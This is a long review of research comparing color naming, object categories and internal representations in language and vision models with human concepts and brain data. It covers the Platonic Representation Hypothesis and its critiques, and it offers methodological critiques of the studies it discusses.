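Every model's accuracy dropped by 15 to 24 points on the full set. Some drop is unavoidable because people also disagree more about colors that lie between categories. The standard of comparison also changed from people to models of people, so the figures don't show how much worse the vision-language models are than a typical person on the harder chips.

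The models shared 21 color terms, which made up 67.7 percent of all answers on the 957 samples. These are the eleven basic English terms and ten others, such as "teal", "peach" and "maroon". Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that the terms stand for perceptual categories that emerge naturally from training on pictures and text. But the models learned from English writers who use these words, so we would expect them to share a vocabulary. The shared vocabulary also doesn't show that two models apply "teal" to the same colors.

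The models differed in how finely they named colors. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM used the 21 shared terms in more than 88 percent of their answers, while Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used them in only about half, often adding words like "light" or "dark" in the rest. The models with larger vocabularies named colors less consistently. For 24 color names, GLM4.1V gave at least one sample that name all 100 times. Qwen2.5 had only two such names.

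Color names also depended on the object. When the color samples appeared on rendered objects, InternVL3 added words like "light" and "dark" in about 54 percent of its answers for sofas but in 6.4 percent for cubes. Tests with plain color patches therefore don't fully show how these models name colors in photographs.

### Changing the language model behind the same vision network

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also compared four versions of InternVL that share a vision network design and training strategy but have language models of different sizes. The versions named colors differently, which suggests that color names do not come entirely from the vision network. The 21 common terms made up 73 percent of answers with the smallest language model, 60 percent with the 8-billion-weight model and 79 percent with the largest, which has 14 billion weights. "Brown" made up 10 percent of answers with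 the smallest model and 3 percent with the 8-billion-weight model.

The language model thus affects which color words are produced, though their number doesn't simply rise or fall with the model's size. Whether the language model also changes the categories is less clear. A model that uses "dark orange" where another uses "brown" may distinguish the same colors and only label them differently. The experiment counted color terms but didn't compare their boundaries. As described earlier, CLIP's image encoder had fairly human-like color categories even without the text encoder, so a language model might add names to divisions that the vision network already contains. Comparing the boundaries of each version's color terms with the categories read out from its vision network would help separate the language model's contribution from the vision network's.

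### Languages other than English

The team repeated the naming task in nine more languages and again counted the terms that all the models used. Chinese had 22, slightly more than English. Spanish had 13, German 9, Russian 8, Italian and Portuguese 7 each, and French, Japanese and Korean 6 each. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the gap to too little training text in most of these languages. Counts differed even between related languages such as Spanish and French.

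The counts are a poor measure of how well a model has learned a language's color system. The French list omits "vert", the ordinary word for green, although green was the most common color in the models' French responses. A word drops off the list if even one model doesn't use it, perhaps because that model's response contains another form of the word or is in another language. The researchers point out that the number also depends on which models they chose. The results show that agreement among models in English doesn't carry over to other languages, but not whether any single model divides colors as French or Korean speakers do.

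*Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara, 2024) compared GPT models with Japanese speakers in more detail. The study used a survey of 12,369 people in Japan that asked eight questions about each of 17 colors, on topics such as taste, emotion and landscape. For each question, people chose the word they associated most with the color from ten options. The researchers asked several GPT models each question 100 times in Japanese, with the options in random order, and counted how often a model chose the most popular human answer.

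GPT-3 scored close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, while GPT-4o had a median of about 50 percent when it received the colors as pictures and about 40 percent when it received them as numbers. GPT-4o did especially well on taste, linking red with "spicy" and yellow with "sour", as the participants did. It did worse on emotions, and all the models had trouble with several blues and purples. The participants linked blue most often with "sad", but that was not any model's top choice.

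People often disagreed with one another too, which puts GPT-4o's median score of 50 percent in context. The median entropy of their answers was about 1.9 nats, compared with 2.3 if all ten words had been equally popular. At an entropy of 1.9 or more, the most popular word can have received at most about 45 percent of the votes, so on at least half of the questions a randomly chosen participant would have given the most popular answer less than half the time. A model that always knew the majority's choice could have scored 100 percent, so GPT-4o falls well short of predicting the group, though it may still resemble an individual participant.

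Fukushima and colleagues also measured how much the associations differed between each pair of colors, and correlated these differences with those in people's associations. The correlation was 0.32 for GPT-3 and around 0.7 for the later models, with no clear differences among them. GPT-4o was much better than GPT-3.5 at choosing the same words as people, but not clearly better at reproducing which colors have similar associations.

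## Object concepts in language models

People write about kinds of objects much more often than about exact shades of color, and they sometimes state outright that a robin is a bird, so we should expect a language model to represent robins and sparrows as similar. How closely its concepts resemble human ones is less clear, and the answer depends partly on the method. Some researchers compare the numbers a model uses to represent words, while others ask the model to judge objects.

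### Clusters of words and human categories

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate several hundred items by how well they exemplified their categories. People rated an orange as a very typical fruit and a squash as a poor example of one. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg later showed that category membership itself is a matter of degree.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares human category data with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights. The team digitized the human data from two of Rosch's studies and the one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. Most of the models were decoders, such as Llama, which predict the next word from the words before it. A few were encoders, such as BERT, which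 use the text on both sides of a word. The comparison also included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed embedding based on the words that tend to appear near it.

A newer model has several embeddings for the same word. It looks up the input embedding before any processing, so that embedding is the same in every sentence. Each later layer produces a new embedding that reflects the context, which here was a sentence of the form "This is a robin". Shani and colleagues used k-means to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how well the clusters matched those categories with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

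Input embeddings scored about 0.45 on average, and each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large reached 0.60 with only 340 million weights, and Word2Vec and GloVe scored about as well as the best layers of much newer models. Encoders also outperformed decoders in a smaller comparison of models with similar training data.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. The team chose each model's best layer using the human categories, which favors a high score. An appendix also reports scores for the input embeddings on each of the three datasets separately, and no model listed there exceeds 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. BERT scores higher than the much larger Llama models in both sets of figures, so the ranking is more certain than the level of agreement.

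### How good an example each item is

Shani and colleagues tested typicality by measuring the cosine similarity between the embedding of each item and that of its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They then correlated these similarities with human typicality ratings. The table shows the results for five models on the two larger datasets.

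| Model | Rosch 1975, input | Rosch 1975, best layer for clusters | McCloskey and Glucksberg, input | McCloskey and Glucksberg, best layer for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | – | 0.44 | – |
| CLIP, text part | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.10 |

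Most correlations are weak, and they tend to be even weaker in the layers that separate the categories best. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries between categories but miss much of the structure within them.

The method may be partly to blame. According to the paper's main text, the team compared items with category names, but according to the captions of the full results, it compared them with the center of a cluster. The captions also describe higher human scores as meaning less typical items, so a positive correlation would indicate disagreement unless the team reversed the scale.

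Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, give two further reasons for caution. They leave out input embeddings because these tend to reflect a word's identity more than its meaning in context. They also subtract the average embedding before calculating cosine similarity, because a model's embeddings tend to point in nearly the same direction. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), the similarity is −1. Raw cosine similarities, like those in the typicality test, can therefore make words look alike even when the model represents them differently.

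Researchers can also test typicality through a model's predictions. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) took the examples that Italian speakers named most and least readily for a concept and put each into a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y". It tested whether the sentence with the more readily named example was more predictable for a model. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was right 47 percent of the time for the most similar pairs and 61 percent for the most different ones.

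When models name examples themselves, they favor typical members more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models with the first answers of American students from around 2004. Oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers for its category but 31 percent of the students'. For "a fruit", 14 percent of the students answered orange, compared with only 3 of 828 model answers. The models clearly have information about which examples are typical, but the exaggeration needn't lie in their concepts. A model that always gives its most probable answer would say "oak" every time, even if it assigned oak a probability of only 31 percent.

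### Why model clusters score as more efficient

Shani and colleagues also asked whether the human categories or the models' clusters make a better compromise between simplicity and meaning. They scored each grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

where a lower score is better and β, the weight given to distortion, was 1. The first term is complexity, the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is:

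I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

Here N is the number of items and n_c the number in category c. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding e_i and the center ē_c of its category:

distortion = (1/N) Σ ‖e_i − ē_c‖²

Unlike the information bottleneck (IB) objective used for color, this one contains no listener and no estimate of how often people need each word.

The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues infer that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less compact concepts that support flexible reasoning.

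That inference depends on distances that have to come from the models' embeddings, because the human data contain ratings but no coordinates. K-means minimizes the distortion in the formula in that same space, so for a given number of clusters, the human categories cannot have lower distortion than the best k-means solution.

Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the flying fish at 1, the penguin at 3 and the salmon at 4. Suppose also that people place the robin and the salmon at the same positions as the model does, but put the penguin at 1 and the flying fish at 3.

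| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | L with the model's distances | L with human distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin; flying fish and salmon | 1 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and flying fish; penguin and salmon | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

Each grouping is more efficient in the space it came from, so the model's clusters would look more efficient in the model's space even if people had divided their own space perfectly.

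The complexity term can further disadvantage the human categories. For ten categories, complexity is highest when all are the same size, at log₂ 10 or about 3.3 bits. Rosch's 1975 data contain 552 items in ten categories, and the closer these categories are to equal size, the closer their complexity is to that maximum. K-means can form clusters of unequal size, which lowers complexity. The difference in complexity would then partly reflect how many examples the psychologists listed for each category.

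Unless researchers standardize the embeddings, their scale also affects the balance between distortion and complexity when β is fixed at 1. Doubling every number in the embeddings quadruples distortion but leaves complexity unchanged. Scale affects the comparison most when the number of clusters differs from the number of human categories, since fewer clusters mean lower complexity.

The finding therefore shows that human categories aren't the most compact groups in a model's own space. They may still be efficient for people, and the study didn't measure human flexibility. In the color studies, which measured distances in a space based on human perception, human naming systems were close to optimal. A fairer test would evaluate both groupings in a space built from human similarity judgments of the same items, and compare each with shuffled versions of itself.

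### Asking models for the odd one out

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used an existing set of 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices among 1,854 everyday objects. They collected about as many choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short description based on sources such as the WordNet database and Wikipedia, and Gemini received photographs.

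These choices cover only 0.44 percent of the 1.06 billion possible triples. The team predicted the rest with the same kind of map as Mahner's team, which gives each object i a list x_i of scores, one for each dimension. The probability that objects i and j are judged the most similar pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)]

where x_i·x_j multiplies the two objects' scores on each dimension and adds up the products. If this sum is 2 for an almond and a cherry and 0.5 for each of them with a satellite, the satellite should be the odd one out 69 percent of the time.

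Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier research had found 66 for people, so the equal number isn't a finding.

| | ChatGPT-3.5, text | Gemini Pro Vision, photographs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Most that any predictor could achieve | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right human category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
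| Dimensions similar to a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The first row shows how well each map predicts the choices of the system it was built from, not how often the models agreed with people. The last row is better evidence of resemblance because it counts dimensions that correlate with a human dimension at more than 0.4. All three maps had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. People also had dimensions for red, white and black and for tubular shapes, which ChatGPT-3.5 lacked. The models divided some areas more finely, for example with separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals.

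The team also compared the maps with brain scans of people looking at photographs. It measured how strongly the similarity between photographs on each map correlated with the similarity in the brain activity they produced. By this measure, the text-based map performed about 60 percent as well as the human map, and the multimodal one about 85 percent as well. When the team instead predicted activity at individual points in the brain, the text-based map reached about 90 percent and the multimodal one nearly matched the human map. The match was especially good in regions that respond to bodies, faces and scenes. However, the models hadn't judged these photographs, so the team trained additional models to estimate where each photograph belonged on each map. These additional models may account for some of the match.

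### What pictures add

Gemini's map was closer to the human one, particularly for shape and spatial arrangement, but it still had no specific dimensions for red or black. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pictures, because the two models came from different companies and ChatGPT-3.5 judged a general description of a kind of object, while Gemini judged one example with a particular color and texture. Du and colleagues expect that a text-only model would come closer to people if it were given descriptions of the individual photographs.

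In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained without sensory experience matched the human ratings less well for features tied to the senses and movement than for other features, which supports the idea that the senses matter for human-like concepts.

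Language models can judge color similarity quite well when asked about it, so a model with no color dimension may still have information about color. In the odd-one-out task, the model also has to treat color as relevant to the choice. In one of Du's examples, people based their choice on the color red, while ChatGPT-3.5 based its choice on whether the objects were protective. A dictionary-style definition of an object may not mention color at all.

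### Embeddings and judgments in the same model

Shani and colleagues couldn't test closed models because they needed access to embeddings, while Du and colleagues could because they needed only the models' answers. This is one reason the studies seem to disagree, but they also measured different things. Du and colleagues tested similarity across many categories and didn't test typicality. For category membership, they calculated the center of each human category from labeled examples and assigned new objects to the nearest center. That is easier than finding the groups without labels, as Shani and colleagues did by clustering. Both studies found that models separate broad categories well.

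Du and colleagues also compared the two methods using all triples of 48 objects. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the similarities from its choices correlated at 0.55 with those from its embeddings. The choices matched human similarities at 0.51 and the embeddings at 0.49, so the model looked about equally human-like with either method. For Qwen2-VL, which processes pictures and text, the match was 0.70 for choices and 0.42 for embeddings. But the embeddings came only from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes pictures, while the choices came from the whole model, so the difference may show what the language part adds.

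Schiekiera and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2026, with 5,000 nouns and eight models of 7 to 14 billion weights. In a forced-choice task, a model was given a word with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, each word was compared with every other word once. In a free-association task, the model produced five related words, 126 times for each noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar answers.

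Similarities from forced choice correlated with those from the embeddings at an average of 0.43, and those from free association at only 0.18. Free answers are spread over so many words that two nouns often share few answers. For forced choice, the correlation was 0.46 when the embeddings came from the task's own instructions but 0.35 when they were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. A model's judgments thus reveal something about its embeddings, but neither can replace the other. The study didn't compare the models with people, so it doesn't show which method reveals more human-like concepts.

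How researchers obtain an embedding can also change their conclusions about the same model. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 a few definitions paired with words, then gave it a new definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it produce the word. They used the embedding from which the model predicted the answer, so it represented the described concept rather than an isolated word.

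These embeddings assigned 91 percent of objects to the right human category. They matched 52 percent of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 43 percent for an older method with fixed word embeddings and a ceiling of 68 percent. They also captured differences within categories, such as how fast or large animals are. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. In Shani's test, the same Llama model's embeddings barely reflected typicality. Speed and size aren't typicality, but the result makes it unlikely that the model lacks detailed structure within categories.

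People's concepts may be more consistent across tasks than those of language models. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared lists of features with similarity judgments for the same 30 items. The two tasks showed a consistent conceptual structure in people but not in the models. If that also holds for newer models, there may be no single answer to how human-like a model's concepts are.

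### Categories already named in the text

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites Du's results as evidence that models and people arrive at similar representations. But ChatGPT-3.5 learned from text written by people who already had words for animals, food and furniture, and who used those words to explain other words. Its agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a system trained without human text would form the same categories.

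The task may also have supplied categories, since dictionary definitions often start with a broader category, such as "bird" for a robin. This could explain why the text-only model placed more objects in the right category than Gemini did, although Gemini's dimensions were more human-like overall.

Word2Vec and GloVe rely on which words occur near each other, yet their clusters matched human categories about as well as those of far larger models. This suggests that much of the category structure is easy to extract from text. The larger models' match with human categories is therefore weak evidence that large language models have any special tendency to form human-like concepts.

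Shani and colleagues found another sign that training text matters when they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Larger models matched the human categories better than smaller ones in these languages, but not in English. They attribute this to the smaller models having seen too little text in the other languages. But the test used machine translations of English items, so it doesn't show whether a model working in Russian groups objects as Russian speakers do.

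Newer models may learn human categories even more directly. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the 66 human dimensions, including "animal-related", "red" and "tubular", to make multimodal models more human-like. If a model trained this way later matches people on the odd-one-out task, the match will partly reflect its training on human choices.

Researchers could test how much a language model's object categories depend on category names in human text by training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text without the sentences that contain names such as "bird" or "furniture". If robins and sparrows still clustered together in the second model, category names couldn't be the only cause. Human choices could still influence the cluster, because the people who wrote the remaining sentences chose which properties of a robin to mention.

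## Shared world, shared data or shared design as the cause of convergence

Language models and vision networks learn from very different material, yet both separate animals from vehicles roughly as people do. They may all agree because they have learned about the same world, but the networks' training data also overlap, and researchers give the networks similar tasks and designs. Some of the agreement may also come from the way researchers measure it.

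### Two hypotheses about a shared world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, so a network that learns enough from either should end up with the same model.

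"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that larger networks will have more similar representations, partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger network is also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. These last two reasons concern the design of networks, so even this hypothesis doesn't attribute convergence to the world alone.

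Their mathematical argument assumes an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. A contrastive network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its best solution makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [ P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a,b) is the probability that they occur together. If red and orange occur together three times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 3. Pictures and sentences that correspond one to one occur together equally often, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

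Real pictures and sentences don't correspond this neatly. A belief in free speech, for example, is easy to write about but hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and expect networks to develop similar representations only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information.

They also tested the idea on color. Color similarities based on which colors occur together in small photographs roughly matched those from language models, and both resembled CIELAB, a color space designed to reflect how people perceive color differences. Pictures and text thus each contain enough information to recover much of human color similarity, although people took the pictures and wrote the text.

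The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, similarly holds that many kinds of learners will find the same abstractions because the world makes certain summaries useful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a limited version for two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables. Roughly, a hidden variable is natural if each part of the observations is enough to work it out and the parts give no further information about one another once it is known.

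A coin with an unknown bias is a simple example. After thousands of flips, either half of the results is enough to calculate the bias almost exactly, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one half from the other. A second agent might use a different variable, M, that also makes the two halves independent once its value is known. For any fixed value of M, the bias calculated from one half is then independent of the bias calculated from the other. But the two are also always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. M therefore determines the bias, and the second agent can translate the first agent's concept into its own. Wentworth and Lorell show that this result also holds when the conditions are met only approximately.

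Kinds of animals seem to fit these conditions better than color categories do. Many parts of a dog reveal that it is a dog. But even if someone already knows that a painted chip is green, they still learn the exact shade of its right half by seeing its left half, so the chip's natural variable could be its exact shade but not the category "green". The proof also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions, so it doesn't show that agents with different training data will end up with the same concepts.

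### Counting shared neighbors

Huh and colleagues measured agreement with mutual nearest neighbors. For each item, this method finds the k most similar items in each network and calculates the share that both networks have in common:

score = (number of neighbors in common) / k

The overall score is the average over all items. The following example uses five pictures for a vision network, their captions for a language model, and k = 2.

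| Item | Neighbors in the vision network | Neighbors in the language model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat on a sofa | sofa, dog | dog, wolf | 0.5 |
| Sofa | cat, dog | bus, cat | 0.5 |
| Bus | sofa, wolf | sofa, dog | 0.5 |

The average is 0.7, but two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average because each item has only four possible neighbors. The method also ignores distance. The sofa counts as a neighbor of the bus even if the two have little in common, because no other available item is more similar.

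Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than weaker ones did. Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Their score was the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbors that were the same in both networks. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbors in ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the team leaves open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

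Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers' goals could cause convergence, independently of a shared reality. Researchers often want systems that reason and perform as people do, so they may favor designs that lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge.

### Correcting the scores for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises some scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), even for unrelated networks. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers are more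 likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, they paired pictures with captions at random, recalculated the score, and repeated this many times. The corrected score is

max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

where s is the original score and τ is a threshold that only about 5 percent of the random scores exceed. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is only 0.07. When s is the best match over all layers, the team also takes the best match after each random pairing.

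Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with its mutual nearest neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Further tests showed that better models were more alike in which items are neighbors but not in how far apart those neighbors are. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other rather than on the overall arrangement of items.

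*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. Mutual nearest neighbors compares which items are closest to each other, while CKA depends on how similar all the items are to one another. The difference in results therefore doesn't by itself show that networks agree locally and disagree globally.

### Larger collections and newer models

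The Wikipedia test may also be too easy. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle, so a vision network and a language model may agree. With millions of items, they may reasonably disagree, because the vision network may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision network with a language model on collections of different sizes. The score is the average fraction of an item's nearest neighbors that the two networks share. With ten neighbors per item, it was 0.135 for 1,024 items but 0.008 for 15 million. In the collection of 15 million, the two networks have a neighbor in common for at most about one item in twelve. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in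 the larger collections, so the drop isn't an unavoidable effect of collection size.

The score stayed stable when the number of neighbors was always 1 percent of the collection, about the same share as ten neighbors among the original 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original test results, and the local agreement that survived Gröger's correction, mostly reflected agreement about broad kinds of things.

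They also tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. The original trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well each predicted text, but agreement with vision models leveled off when they ranked them by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Longer captions increased agreement, as Huh and colleagues had found, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words.

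One result fits less well with their conclusion that vision and language networks disagree mainly in fine detail. Using ImageNet pictures with long captions, they measured how well the similarities between pictures in one network correlated with those in another. Within a class, such as one breed of dog, the correlation between vision and language networks was 77 to 85 percent of that between two vision networks. For class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. The gap was therefore about as large between classes as within them. The drop in shared neighbors is better evidence for their conclusion.

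These critiques weaken the claim that networks are converging on one complete representation of reality more than claims about categories, because a division into animals, food and vehicles needs only coarse agreement. Separating the effects of the world, the data and the networks' design requires a different kind of experiment.

### Changing the data or the task

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks and controlled how much their training had in common. In one experiment, both networks had the same design and learned the same classes, but the share of identical training examples varied. In another, both trained on the same pictures of colored shapes and digits, and only the labels varied. One network might learn to classify the pictures by shape and the other by digit, or both might learn the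 full combination of shape, digit and color.

Nearly all the networks tested had more similar representations when their data or tasks overlapped more, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. In the experiment with identical pictures, however, the number of classes rose from 8 or 10 to 800 as the tasks became more alike, so the networks may have become more similar partly because their labels required them to represent more of each picture.

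In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a DINOv3 network for the same length of time, each on 10 million unlabeled images. One copy was trained on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. The team then measured how well each network's activity predicted the brain activity of people looking at photographs.

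Training improved the match for all three copies, even the one trained on pictures of cells. The copy trained on ordinary photographs had the best match in both early and late visual processing. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because brains also learn from such scenes. But the test used ordinary photographs too, so the other two copies had to process unfamiliar kinds of images. A test that also included satellite and cell images would help to separate these explanations.

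Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared 72 networks in an earlier paper, *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, and found that even large differences in design hardly affected how well the networks predicted human brain activity. The training task mattered more, and networks that learned to categorize or learned without labels did relatively well. They also found that adjusting the weight of each feature improved the predictions considerably, so a match could also come from the method of comparison. Raugel's team objects that studies of ready-made networks usually change the design, task and data together. According to Huh and colleagues, later work by Conwell's group found that training data play a large role.

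Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They used 50 dimensions to describe how each network represents 22,248 object pictures, much as earlier researchers had done for human judgments. They measured a dimension's universality by how strongly it reappeared in the other networks on average, corrected for chance. They then compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect.

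| What varied | What stayed about the same | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Design, 64 networks | ImageNet pictures and labels | Not significant |
| Task, 23 networks | Design and pictures | Highest for recognizing objects and scenes |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 classes, 12 networks | Design family | Not significant |
| Collection of captioned web pictures, 7 networks | Design and training method | Little variation |

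Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains universality, and suggest that it reflects the visual world itself. But the seven web collections all contain pictures that people posted with text, so exchanging one for another is a small change. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106, so the choice of pictures can matter when it is narrow enough. The result for design is also uncertain. Within the margin of error, design could explain anywhere from none to almost 30 percent of the variation.

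### Dimensions shared with the brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether the features that many networks share are also the ones they share with people. They split each network's activity into separate dimensions and tested how well they could predict each one from the other networks' activity, and then from brain scans of eight people looking at the same 872 photographs.

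The table shows the correlation between a dimension's universality and its similarity to brain activity. The last column adjusts for differences in how much of a network's activity each dimension accounts for.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Correlation | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, 20 networks | Design, task and pictures | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Design, 19 networks | Task and pictures | 0.65 | 0.40 |
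| Task, 9 networks | Design and pictures | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, 20 untrained networks | Design | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small number appeared in nearly all the trained networks and matched the brain well. A trained network reduced to its five or ten most universal dimensions was about as similar to the brain overall as the full network, or slightly more so. Very few dimensions matched the brain but appeared only with a particular design or task.

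In late layers, the universal dimensions grouped pictures by content, such as people, animals, food and sports. Mahner and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to label the dimensions of the networks they studied. Raters saw no clear pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions but in only 4 percent of the most universal ones, which mostly represented kinds of objects. The more universal half of a network's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices only slightly better than the other half, with 42 percent accuracy compared to 37 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent.

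Chen and Bonner offer two possible explanations for the shared dimensions. They could be an efficient way to encode natural images, or they could represent the causes of those images, such as objects and materials. Both explanations attribute the dimensions largely to the world. However, the networks within each trained set learned from the same images, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the world from the effect of the choice of photographs. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on different collections, including one of faces and one of places, and still found shared dimensions that matched the brain.

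### Networks that have learned nothing

The high correlation for untrained networks means that their more universal dimensions matched the brain better than their less universal ones did. Even the best matches were much weaker than in trained networks, so the correlation doesn't show that untrained networks resemble the brain more. The universal dimensions in their late layers mostly reflected simple features, such as gradual changes in brightness. Random filters respond to such features without any learning because photographs contain them.

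Other comparisons show a large effect of training. In the study by Raugel's team, training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity from 0.03 to 0.09 for the largest network. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports that a trained network predicted brain responses much more accurately than an untrained one of the same design. With the design fixed, training on varied objects or places also gave better predictions than training on faces.

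An untrained network can match human judgments because of its design or because of the format of its input. Researchers can separate the two by applying the same measure to the raw input. If the pixels match human judgments equally well, the network's design has added nothing to the match. Mahner and colleagues tested raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks, and found almost no universal dimensions in any of them.

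Design can still matter when an untrained network is a poor match, because it can also influence what the network learns. Researchers can test this only by training different designs on the same data for the same task, as in the comparisons of 19 and 64 networks.

### Working out the cause of a match

If a network trained without human labels groups pictures as people do, labels aren't necessary for the match, but people's choice of pictures may still explain it. To test this, researchers would need pictures that nobody selected for their subject, such as those from cameras that take photographs at fixed intervals in many places.

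If the match between a model's categories and human ones changes with the culture that produced the data, this suggests that the data caused the match. For example, GPT-4 divided blues differently in Russian than in English. Agreement across cultures is harder to interpret. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which models trained on English, Chinese and French represented the meaning of a story in a common space. This could be because the three languages describe the same world, but it could also be because their speakers share many concerns and translate one another's texts. Models can also agree about what happens in a story even when their languages divide colors or relatives differently.

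Removing one cause at a time can also mislead, because causes can depend on one another. Suppose a small network trained on satellite images has a match score of 0.2 with people. Switching to ordinary photographs or to a larger network raises the score to 0.3, but doing both raises it to 0.7. Photographs add 0.1 for the small network and 0.4 for the large one, so no single figure describes their share. Raugel and colleagues found that the effects of network size, length of training and type of image depended on one another. Earlier experiments that removed one factor, such as the uneven human hue curve or the task of recognizing objects, therefore show that the factor mattered in that setting, but not what share of the match it explains in general.

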